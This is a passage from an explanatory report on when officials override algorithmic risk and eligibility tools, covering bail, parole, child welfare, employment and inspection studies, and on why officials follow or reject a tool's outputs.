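Even an accurate override rate gives little idea of how well officials are deciding. Suppose that a system produces a yes-or-no output in 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Replacing a wrong output always gives the right answer, and replacing a right one always gives a wrong answer. Four officials each handle all 10,000 cases:

| What the official does | Override rate | Errors corrected | Errors added | Correct decisions |
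| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Overrides 500 true errors | 5% | 500 | 0 | 9,500 |
| Overrides 500 cases at random | 5% | About 50 | About 450 | About 8,600 |
| Overrides all 1,000 errors and 500 correct outputs | 15% | 1,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

Suppose one output in ten is wrong. An official who overrides 5% of 10,000 outputs at random corrects only about 50 errors. She makes about 900 more wrong decisions than an official who also overrides 5% but overrides only errors. An official who overrides 15% can make as few wrong decisions as the better of these two.

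More generally, let *a* be the share of outputs that are correct, *r* the override rate and *q* the share of overrides that replace a wrong output. The share of correct decisions is then

*a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

Overrides improve the total only if *q* is above one half. For the random official, *q* is 0.1, which gives 0.9 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.86. If an agency publishes *r* without *q*, readers can't tell whether overrides help or harm. Estimating *q* requires finding out which outputs were wrong, which is much harder than counting changes.

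A one-way rule like VioGén's, which lets officials raise a risk level but not lower it, complicates this further. Martínez Garay notes that the ministry designed the tool to miss as few women in danger as possible and accepts many false alarms in return. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 errors in the example were overestimates of risk. Officials could then correct at most 200 errors, so even with perfect judgement they would override only 2% of the outputs. VioGén also has several levels, so an officer can replace one wrong level with another. The errors also differ in harm, because leaving a woman in danger without protection is worse than protecting one who turns out to be safe.

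### What a count includes and misses

Police use VioGén to assess the same woman repeatedly, so it matters whether the override rate refers to assessments or to women. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of between eight and nine each. If officers raised the risk level in 5% of assessments at random, a woman with eight assessments would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of having her level raised at least once. The real share of women is probably lower, because officers are likely to raise the same women's levels several times.

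RisCanvi poses a similar problem because it assigns a level to each of five kinds of risk. If validators changed one of the five levels in 50 out of 1,000 full assessments, they would have changed 5% of the assessments but only 1% of the levels.

Officers can also change VioGén's result by changing the answers. The 2025 protocol lets them complete the initial form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report and counts as the official assessment. This mainly lets them replace "don't know" with real information, but an officer who distrusts the first result could also revise the answers until the risk level looks right. The file would then show agreement with the result, as with the correction to Ruth's earnings.

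Officers exercise much of their judgement while filling in the form, before the system produces an output they could override. Two policewomen told Martínez Garay and colleagues that nearly every indicator requires an assessment of their own, such as whether a man's jealousy is excessive or whether sex was forced. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer these questions differently from one who doesn't, so the risk level an officer accepts may partly reflect her own judgement.

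A woman The Star calls Luz was repeatedly rated low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her level rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. If the new level came from fuller answers on the form, it would not count as an override, even though it greatly changed her protection.

The police figure also leaves out judges' decisions. A judge in Málaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women whose VioGén risk level is negligible or low, and sometimes finds no danger when the level is medium or high.

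Outsiders can't easily produce a better figure. The ministry gave the Valencia researchers samples of assessments, but these contained almost none of the risk indicators, and the first sample had no information about repeat attacks. Juan José López Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence, told the BBC that an external audit could endanger the women in the system. Publishing national totals of how many risk levels officers raised each year, and from which starting level, would pose much less danger. Catalonia publishes anonymised RisCanvi data for any researcher to download, and Martínez Garay suggests that the ministry do the same for VioGén.

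## Whether overrides make decisions better or worse

An agency can tell that overriding Ruth's nil award was right, because her payslips show what she earned. Predictions are harder to check. If a tool rates a defendant as high risk and a judge keeps him in jail until his trial, nobody learns what he would have done if released.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Nobody observes what would have happened under the option an official rejected, so it is hard to compare her decisions with the ones the algorithm would have made. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because officials' own decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning a known outcome.

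Ignoring the missing outcomes can make overrides look better or worse than they were. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, but a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, eight (10%) miss a court date or commit a new crime. If ten of the 20 detained defendants would have done the same, the tool's rate for all 100 would have been 18%, and the judge identified a real risk. If none of them would have, the tool's rate would have been 8%, and she detained 20 people unnecessarily.

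Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had to deal with missing outcomes when they studied bail in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. They filled in those outcomes with the best case and then with the worst, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### Comparing an official with the algorithm

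Their solution uses the court's rota. About 60 judges took turns sitting around the clock, so defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less by luck. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people. If the defendants one judge released got into more trouble than those another released, the likely reason was how the judges chose whom to release.

Judges also differ in how many people they release, which isn't the same as how well they choose. A strict judge who releases only a few very safe defendants will see little misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is

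Δ = *M* − *A*

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the defendants she released and *A* is the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share. In words, it is the official's outcome rate minus the algorithm's at the same rate of release. Misconduct is bad, so a positive Δ means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but is stricter, has a Δ of zero.

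The court records contain *M* but not *A*, because judges detained some of the low-scoring defendants whom the algorithm would have released. To estimate *A*, the researchers look only at defendants below the relevant score. Every judge handled a more or less random slice of this group. If one of them had released her whole slice, her misconduct rate would be a direct estimate of *A*. Where no judge did, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate within the group, *m*, against the share of the group she released, *s*, and fit a straight line:

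*m* = β₀ + β₁(*s* − 1)

At *s* = 1 the last term disappears, so β₀ estimates what would happen if a judge released everyone in the group. In an invented example, judges who released 85% of the group saw 12% misconduct and those who released 95% saw 13%. A straight line through these two points reaches 13.5% at full release. If a judge with the matching overall release rate had 16% misconduct among the people she released, her Δ is 2.5 percentage points. The researchers repeat this with other cutoff scores to cover the range of release rates in the data.

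Angelova and colleagues based part of their test of overrides on an earlier method. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate defendants' average risk by race.

The result depends on the accuracy of the extrapolated line. Extrapolation is most reliable when some officials already make the same decision in nearly every case, because the line then extends only a short way beyond the data. The method also requires that officials affect the outcome only through the decision under study, and that the analyst knows what the officials are trying to achieve. The officials' aim is unusually clear in bail decisions, because the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

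### What bail judges' overrides did

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 on the risk of a new arrest. Judges could override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

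Misconduct among the people the judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than a random number generator. The second estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could easily be half or nearly all of the judges. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91%.

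Of the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If everyone had been released, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have missed court or been arrested again, though with a wide margin of error. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 incidents per 100 defendants, because people in jail can't miss court or commit crimes outside.

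The judges knew little about a defendant beyond what was in a written report. The report included details that the tool didn't use, such as a description of the charges and where the defendant lived. Judges generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and usually included no questions to the defendant. Still, about 10% of them did better than the tool. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, so this wasn't just luck. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so an agency couldn't have found them by looking at override rates.

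Angelova and colleagues published the study in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025 with the same main result, that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Swedish caseworkers and the unemployed

Sweden's Public Employment Service also assigns people to caseworkers more or less by chance. Someone who registers as unemployed chooses a time for a first remote meeting without knowing which caseworker will take it. Rambjer (2025) used this chance assignment in *Prediction versus Discretion* to apply the bail method to decisions about who should get help finding work.

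Before the meeting, an algorithm estimates the person's chance of finding work within six months without help. It uses 26 inputs, including age, gender, country of birth, education, past unemployment, and the median income and unemployment rate in the person's postcode area. It adds the predicted chances of full-time and part-time work to get a score between 0 and 1.

The caseworker sees a recommendation but not the score. The recommendation is for the person to search for work alone, get job search assistance from a private company, or get intensive support such as training or a language course. Rambjer combines the last two, and "programme" below means either of them.

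People who scored above a cutoff got the recommendation to search alone. Until 7 September 2022, the cutoff was 0.2 for anyone who had been out of work for up to 250 days. From 8 September, it stayed at 0.2 only for the first 180 days and then rose, so a person with an unchanged score became more likely to get a programme as time went on.

Caseworkers had plenty of room to improve on the algorithm, which classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Some of the outcomes it was trained on were also wrong. In a manual check, the agency found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or full-time studies missing from its registers.

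The rules on deviating from a recommendation were strictest around job search assistance. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into it from either of the other recommendations. The agency strongly advised against moving people out of it, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason. In all other cases they could decide freely. In April 2023 the agency introduced a new model and dropped the committee rule, so the findings describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

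Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions from 2022 by 892 caseworkers, who deviated from the recommendation in about 13% of cases. They departed from 9% of the recommendations to search for work alone and 54% of the recommendations for a programme. Some of these deviations were probably not disagreements, because the agency's data has no field for the final assignment and Rambjer often had to infer it from whether the person started a programme within three months. If someone found a job while waiting for a place, the case could therefore be counted as an override.

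The outcome in this study is the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. A high rate is good, so here a negative Δ means that the official did worse than the algorithm. When both left the same share of jobseekers to search alone, the caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, and only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm. The unadjusted rates were almost equal, at 56.5% for the caseworkers and what would have been 56.6% for the algorithm. But the caseworkers left only 87% of jobseekers to search alone, while the algorithm would have left 91%, so the caseworkers' more selective group should have had better prospects.

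However, about 71% of caseworkers did better than random assignment, and the average gain was 0.5 points. One sentence in the paper calls this a loss, but the table and the 71% both indicate a gain. The agency's managers also gave up some accuracy by making the cutoff depend on time out of work, which they did to direct help to the long-term unemployed. Without that adjustment, the algorithm's advantage over random assignment would have been about one point larger, which is nearly as much as the caseworkers lost.

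The Swedish estimate depends more on the straight line than the bail estimate does. When Rambjer replaced the line with best and worst cases, the resulting range was too wide to show whether the caseworkers or the algorithm made better decisions.

### Need and benefit are different things

A caseworker can score badly on this measure and still be doing something sensible. She scores well by giving programmes to the people least likely to find work without help. But the agency also wants to raise total employment, and for that it should give programmes to the people who would benefit most from them.

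In a hypothetical case, two jobseekers compete for one place on a programme. Nils has a 20% chance of finding work alone and a 25% chance with the programme. Eva has a 50% chance alone and a 70% chance with it. Eva would benefit more from the place, although Nils has the greater need. Giving it to Nils yields 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 expected jobs, while giving it to Eva yields 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90. Yet if Eva gets the place, Nils searches alone, and the expected employment rate among those outside the programme is 20% instead of 50%. Judged by that rate, the caseworker who chose Eva appears to have made a mistake.

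Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a programme as

α(1 − *y*₀) + (1 − α)(*y*₁ − *y*₀)

Here *y*₀ is a person's chance of work without the programme, *y*₁ is their chance with it, and α is the weight the policymaker puts on need. This weight runs from 0, where only benefit counts, to 1, where only need counts. Nils should get the place if α is above 1/3, and Eva should if it is below. An algorithm that predicts just *y*₀ ranks people correctly under every weighting only if the programme's benefit falls steadily as *y*₀ rises. Bail decisions don't raise this difficulty, because jailing the people who would commit the most misconduct if released also prevents the most misconduct.

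The 1.3-point loss doesn't show whether the caseworkers did harm, because they may have been choosing people like Eva. To check, Rambjer compared total employment among jobseekers who happened to get caseworkers with high and low deviation rates. Going from no deviations to the average rate reduced full-time employment at six months by 1.4 points. If caseworkers were giving less weight to need so they could help people who would benefit more, the gain hadn't appeared by then.

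Six months is a short time to judge a training course, though, because people on a course have less time to look for work and their employment often dips before it improves. The caseworkers also put more people on programmes than the algorithm would have, but Rambjer attributes most of the loss to which people they chose rather than how many. At 12 months, with data on fewer than half of the jobseekers, the estimated effect on employment was about half as large as at six months and could have been zero. Earnings over those 12 months were still about 3% lower. The evidence is against the caseworkers for the first year and does not cover later years.

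How to judge the results for immigrants and natives also depends on how valuable a programme is. The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Some difference was expected because immigrants had poorer job prospects, but after adjusting for this Rambjer still found a gap of about 7 percentage points, and describes it as a bias in favour of immigrants. Caseworkers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to programmes, narrowing the unadjusted gap from 9.5 to 2.6 percentage points, mainly by sending more natives.

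By Rambjer's definition, this made access fairer. But the average rate of deviation reduced natives' full-time employment at six months by about 1.6 percentage points. The estimated loss for immigrants was smaller and could have been zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that overrides affected the two groups differently. If a programme delays work for many of the people who attend it, getting more places does not clearly benefit a group.

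### Overridden risk levels in criminal justice

Prisons and probation services have studied overrides for longer than employment agencies have, usually with a simpler method. Researchers take offenders whose risk level an official changed and check whether the original level or the new one better predicted who reoffended. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people.

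The review measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counted as half. Random ratings would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. In the studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the AUC was 0.674 for the tool's original risk levels and 0.593 for the levels officials chose instead.

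This is a large drop, and it fits the bail results. But the comparison can be unfair to officials, because a risk level affects what happens next. Suppose an officer raises a man's level because she knows that he has gone back to an old gang. He gets closer supervision, which keeps him out of trouble, so he enters the data as a high-risk man who didn't reoffend and her override looks like an error. Where most overrides raise the level, as in Ontario, this could account for some of the fall in accuracy, but the AUC doesn't show how much.

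### Harsher supervision on parole in Georgia

A study of parole in the US state of Georgia, *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), suggests that this is a real possibility. It examined whether people reoffended less after an override, rather than whether the override predicted reoffending. Powell works for the state department that supervises parolees and supplied the data.

Georgia's tool scores each parolee from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision, the most intensive kind, for 9 or 10. The researchers used 8,352 cases with scores next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 or 9), where parolees with similar risks get different recommendations. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended in 1,254 of these cases and lighter supervision in 941.

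Parolees who received stricter overrides were 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Overall, 61% of parolees were arrested again. Lighter overrides made no clear difference, so officers may have saved some effort without increasing crime.

Assamidanov and Powell say that parolees got their officers at random, but officers didn't choose at random whom to treat more strictly. The analysis compares people who got an override with people who didn't and adjusts for known differences. The researchers argue that any remaining bias would lead them to underestimate the reduction, because officers picked people with more violent records. But those people were also older and had fewer arrests for drugs and property crime, which could make them less likely to be arrested for any crime. When the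 researchers added criminal history to the analysis, the estimated reduction shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points. Differences missing from the records might shrink it further.

Even if the whole reduction is real, it may reflect the effect of supervision more than the officers' judgement. If closer supervision reduces crime among parolees generally, an officer who chose parolees at random would also have reduced it. To show that officers know something useful, researchers would have to find that supervision helped the people officers picked more than it would have helped others with the same score, which the Georgia study doesn't test.

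### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, staff on the child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros for information that was on file, such as a family's history with the child welfare service. The county was open about the mistake, which allowed researchers to recalculate the scores and see how staff had reacted to the wrong ones.

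De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared calls for which staff saw similar scores. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose scores should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

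Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, particularly where the tool added a flag. The flag appears when a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those that shouldn't have been flagged, which suggests partial correction. In a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than calls that were correctly left unflagged. Staff may therefore have doubted false flags more than correct ones but still been influenced by them. The later analysis included only 41 false flags, so the evidence is limited.

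The faulty scores weren't a proper experiment either, because the error depended partly on the family's characteristics, and families whose scores were too low did seem to be at greater risk. This doesn't undermine the main finding that staff noticed risk when the tool didn't, but it makes it hard to say how many errors they caught. The evidence on services again has the selective labels problem, because nobody knows which of the families that staff never investigated would have needed help.

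Staff also made investigation rates more equal than the tool alone would have. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring calls, it would have investigated 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls. Staff using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, reducing the gap from 15 points to nine. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score more closely for one group than for the other, and the gap narrowed because of the other information staff used.

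The officials in Allegheny and the bail study faced different tasks, so it is misleading to compare the two simply as a success and a failure. Bail judges were trying to improve on a score that worked as its designers intended, while Allegheny's hotline staff were correcting a score that lacked data they could see. The staff had heard the call and could open the family's records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Ruth's caseworker, who can phone the employer, is in a similar position.

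Another experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills's field study *Better together?* (2025), looks at how people work with an unaltered tool. Rambjer cites it as a case in which collaboration between people and an algorithm improved results in social services. A tool can improve workers' decisions even if their overrides make those decisions less accurate than the tool's own. Suppose workers choose correctly in 70% of cases alone and 75% with a tool, while the tool alone would be right in 80%. The agency was right to give them the tool, and it would also be right to ask them to override it less. An agency that knows only one of these comparisons could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

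### When an official's knowledge helps

The most useful evidence on whether overrides improve decisions comes from the reasons Swedish caseworkers gave for moving people out of job search assistance and leaving them to search alone. Rambjer compared the share of these people who found full-time work within six months with the average of about 56% for jobseekers generally.

| Caseworker's reason for the override | People | Employment compared with the average |
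| --- | --- | --- |
| Already has some work, or will start a job soon | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Likely to find work without help | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation, which employers and unions fund | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers did best when they knew a specific fact directly relevant to the outcome, such as that someone was starting a job the next month and didn't need help looking for one. The algorithm had no input for that. Caseworkers' general impressions of who would find work were also better than chance, but added much less. The difference between the first two rows is large, though the average is only a rough benchmark because people recommended for job search assistance had usually been out of work for months.

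On prediction alone, the last three rows would count against the caseworkers. But in two of them, the caseworkers were following the agency's guidelines, which exclude company board members and people who already get help elsewhere. The recommendations left out these eligibility rules, which the agency could add to the software. The overrides for people who declined are harder to judge, because caseworkers have to take a jobseeker's wishes into account but can insist on a programme. Fewer than one in four of the people they excused found full-time work within six months.

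Extra information helps only if officials give it the right weight. The bail judges all received details that the algorithm didn't use. According to Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct, and too little to the warnings that court staff had noted in the report, which do predict it. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

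Overrides are therefore most likely to improve decisions when an official can check a fact that matters a good deal to the outcome and that the system lacks or has wrong. They are least likely to help when the official has the same information as the algorithm and disagrees on intuition. Recorded reasons can help an agency tell these situations apart. But the Swedish agency required a reason only when a caseworker moved someone out of job search assistance, so nobody can check whether caseworkers had good reasons for putting roughly 11,000 people on a programme against the recommendation to search alone.

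## Why officials follow some outputs and reject others

Ruth's caseworker might leave the nil award in place because she trusts the software, because she has 39 other files to finish, or because she doesn't want to explain to an auditor why she paid 400. The file would look the same in each case. Researchers have several explanations for why officials accept or reject outputs, and these explanations predict different patterns.

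| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Officials accept wrong outputs even when other evidence contradicts them |
| Distrust after seeing errors | Rejections rise after an official has watched the system fail |
| Selective adherence | Officials mainly follow outputs that fit what they already believe |
| Workload | Officials choose the response that takes less effort, especially when busy |
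| Fear of blame | Officials choose the option that is easiest to defend if the case goes wrong |
| Private information | Officials reject outputs when they know something relevant that the system doesn't, and results improve |
| Disagreement with the goal | Officials depart from the output in a consistent direction, even when its prediction is accurate |

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes two forms of automation bias. In the first, people act on a system's bad advice, as Ruth's caseworker would if she left the award at nil with the payslips in front of her. In the second, people miss problems because the system raised no alarm, as she would if she checked only the claims the software had flagged.

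Much of the early evidence on deference to computers came from aviation and similar work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice*, used experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people in public administration defer to computers in particular. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer to computers in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

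The first experiment had 605 participants and the second had 904. The researchers later repeated the design in a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants. In all three, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert.

This is good evidence against a special deference to computers, at least on first contact. It is weaker evidence against automation bias in general, because someone who follows any official-looking prediction against the evidence would do so in both groups, and the comparison would show no difference. A single decision in a survey also cannot show how people respond after a system has been right 200 times in a row. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise thought it was too early to rule out the problem, since officials might come to trust these systems with use.

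A newer experiment compares advice with no advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. The caseworkers helped people apply through nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles; they weren't officials and didn't decide claims. A control group of 31 answered alone. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53% to 100%.

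The suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but wrong ones lowered it sharply. On the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, caseworkers answered 38% correctly with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 19% with a wrong one. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers gave a wrong answer to a question they would probably have got right alone.

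These figures also show how good a chatbot has to be before it helps. Let *b* be accuracy with no suggestion, *c* accuracy with a correct suggestion and *w* accuracy with a wrong one. A chatbot that is right with probability *p* raises average accuracy if *pc* + (1 − *p*)*w* is greater than *b*, which means that

*p* > (*b* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For all 35 questions, the threshold is (38 − 18.5) / (72.9 − 18.5), or about 36%. It is 17% for the hard questions and 81% for the easy ones, though the 81% is a rough figure because there were only four easy questions. A mediocre chatbot could therefore help caseworkers with rules they rarely use but make their routine work worse.

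### Distrust after seeing errors

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for algorithm aversion and automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

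In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Participants treated human advice in much the same way. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from the AI and 6.1% after advice from an analyst. They seem to have been reluctant to give up their own answers, whoever was advising them, rather than distrustful of algorithms in particular.

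Caseworkers in the chatbot experiment also ignored a lot of good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. That distrust can't have come from noticing errors, though, because the caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often, so the same people relied too much on wrong suggestions and too little on right ones.

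Officials at work don't seem to reject these tools on principle either. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, analysed verbatim transcripts of case discussions at a child welfare agency. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded middling ones. When a score clashed with their own view, they said it relied too heavily on a family's history or missed context, and they rarely changed their decision to match. In interviews for Snow's *From satisficing to artificing*, most frontline officials described combining the tool with their own judgement. Some ignored it, and few deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, since officials may not notice it or want to admit it.

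None of these studies tracked the same officials before and after a visible failure, so they don't directly test whether seeing errors causes distrust.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following an output mainly when it fits what the official already believes, including stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in their second experiment by varying the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. An algorithm that made no distinction between ethnic groups could therefore still lead to discrimination if officials acted on its predictions of poor performance for one group and ignored them for another.

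The effect didn't replicate among the civil servants in the third experiment, where the pattern was reversed. The researchers ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the second and third experiments differed in both participants and timing, so the reversal could also be due to the participants being civil servants. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for. One positive result and one reversal don't establish that civil servants usually behave this way.

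In Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen's *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system mostly trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations didn't increase their trust.

Trusting advice more when it agrees with you isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, a system is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases and both wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. When they agree, they are right about 90% of the time (56 out of 62), so the officer has good reason to be confident.

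The officer and the system disagree in 38% of all cases, made up of 24% in which the system is right and 14% in which the officer is right. The system is therefore right in 63% of disagreements. An officer who follows the system only when its output matches her judgment will stay at 70%, the same as without it. If her intuition about some people is a stereotype, a matching output will also make her more confident in decisions she should have doubted.

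### Workload and fear of blame

Busy officials are likely to choose whatever takes less time. If rejecting an output requires a written explanation and accepting it doesn't, they will tend to accept it, which will look like automation bias in the records. But they may reject an output when following it would mean a long drive or a difficult interview. *Coping practices and the spatial dimension of authority design* (Kaplaner, 2023) found that environmental inspectors tended to prioritise industrial plants that were close to their office and posed little environmental risk. No algorithm was involved, but if software had told them to visit distant and dangerous plants first, the same habit would have produced a high override rate.

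An agency could separate the effects of workload and automation bias by comparing how often the same officials catch wrong outputs in busy and quiet weeks. If they catch many more in quiet weeks, lack of time is probably a large part of the problem. Software doesn't necessarily save officials time. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 seconds without.

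Fear of blame could also lead officials either to follow outputs or to override them. An official who follows a bad output can blame the software, but if she overrides a good one, the mistake is hers, which should discourage overrides. But she may also fear being blamed for leaving someone in danger or releasing someone who then commits a crime, which should lead her to override outputs in favour of more cautious decisions.

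The override records only partly fit the explanation that officials fear blame. In Ontario, almost all overrides raised the risk category, as we would expect if officials feared blame. Yet bail judges overrode recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release. The experiments provide little evidence about blame because participants had little to lose. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as the task and the interface.

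### Private information and the restaurant inspectors

Officials often defend their discretion by saying they know things the system doesn't. A manager in one US inspections department cited restaurants near a baseball stadium, which may need more checks around the start of the season. A pilot in another city tested how much such knowledge was worth. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and an earlier working paper with the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues) gives more of the numbers.

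In early 2016, the city asked its inspectors to list restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. It then added the top choices of two algorithms. One averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other, a random forest, combined the predictions of many decision trees and used data from the review site Yelp as well as past violations. Each inspector received a single list in random order and was supposed to work down it. Because the inspectors had made their own choices first, the researchers could see roughly what the inspectors would have done without the algorithms.

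The city gives each violation 1, 2 or 5 points depending on how serious it is. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those picked by either algorithm, a simple average or a random forest, averaged about five points more, and the two algorithms performed about equally well. Yet inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that they alone had picked and fewer than 30% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked.

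On these figures, an inspector who replaced ten of her own choices of restaurant with an algorithm's would have found about 50 more points, equivalent to ten of the most serious violations. The selective labels problem applies here too, because the estimate assumes that uninspected restaurants were as bad as inspected ones. The algorithms may also have been partly predicting which restaurants had had a strict inspector in the past.

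Inspectors most often said they departed from the algorithm's list because it ignored distance. But the algorithm had often recommended a restaurant closer to them than the one they visited next. The restaurants they preferred weren't significantly more overdue for inspection, and their violations weren't more serious. In the published version, which is slightly more favorable to the inspectors than the draft, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to consider other objectives, but find that this didn't improve the results.

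Glaeser and colleagues think inspectors may have relied on rules of thumb, such as the idea that older businesses have more violations. The businesses that inspectors prioritised were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for those the two algorithms prioritised. If inspectors did rely on such rules, they gave most weight to recommendations that matched their experience, as the Dutch police officers did, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Distrust of algorithms is an unlikely explanation, since the city hadn't told inspectors that algorithms chose the extra restaurants.

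Other officials do seem to have useful private information. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly assigned analysts to get their list of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, apparently because managers were better at matching cases to analysts. The algorithm replaced the managers rather than advising them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have known when to override it. The successful overrides in Sweden, where a caseworker knew that someone was about to start a job, are more direct evidence that officials can know when to override.

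### Disagreement with the system's goal

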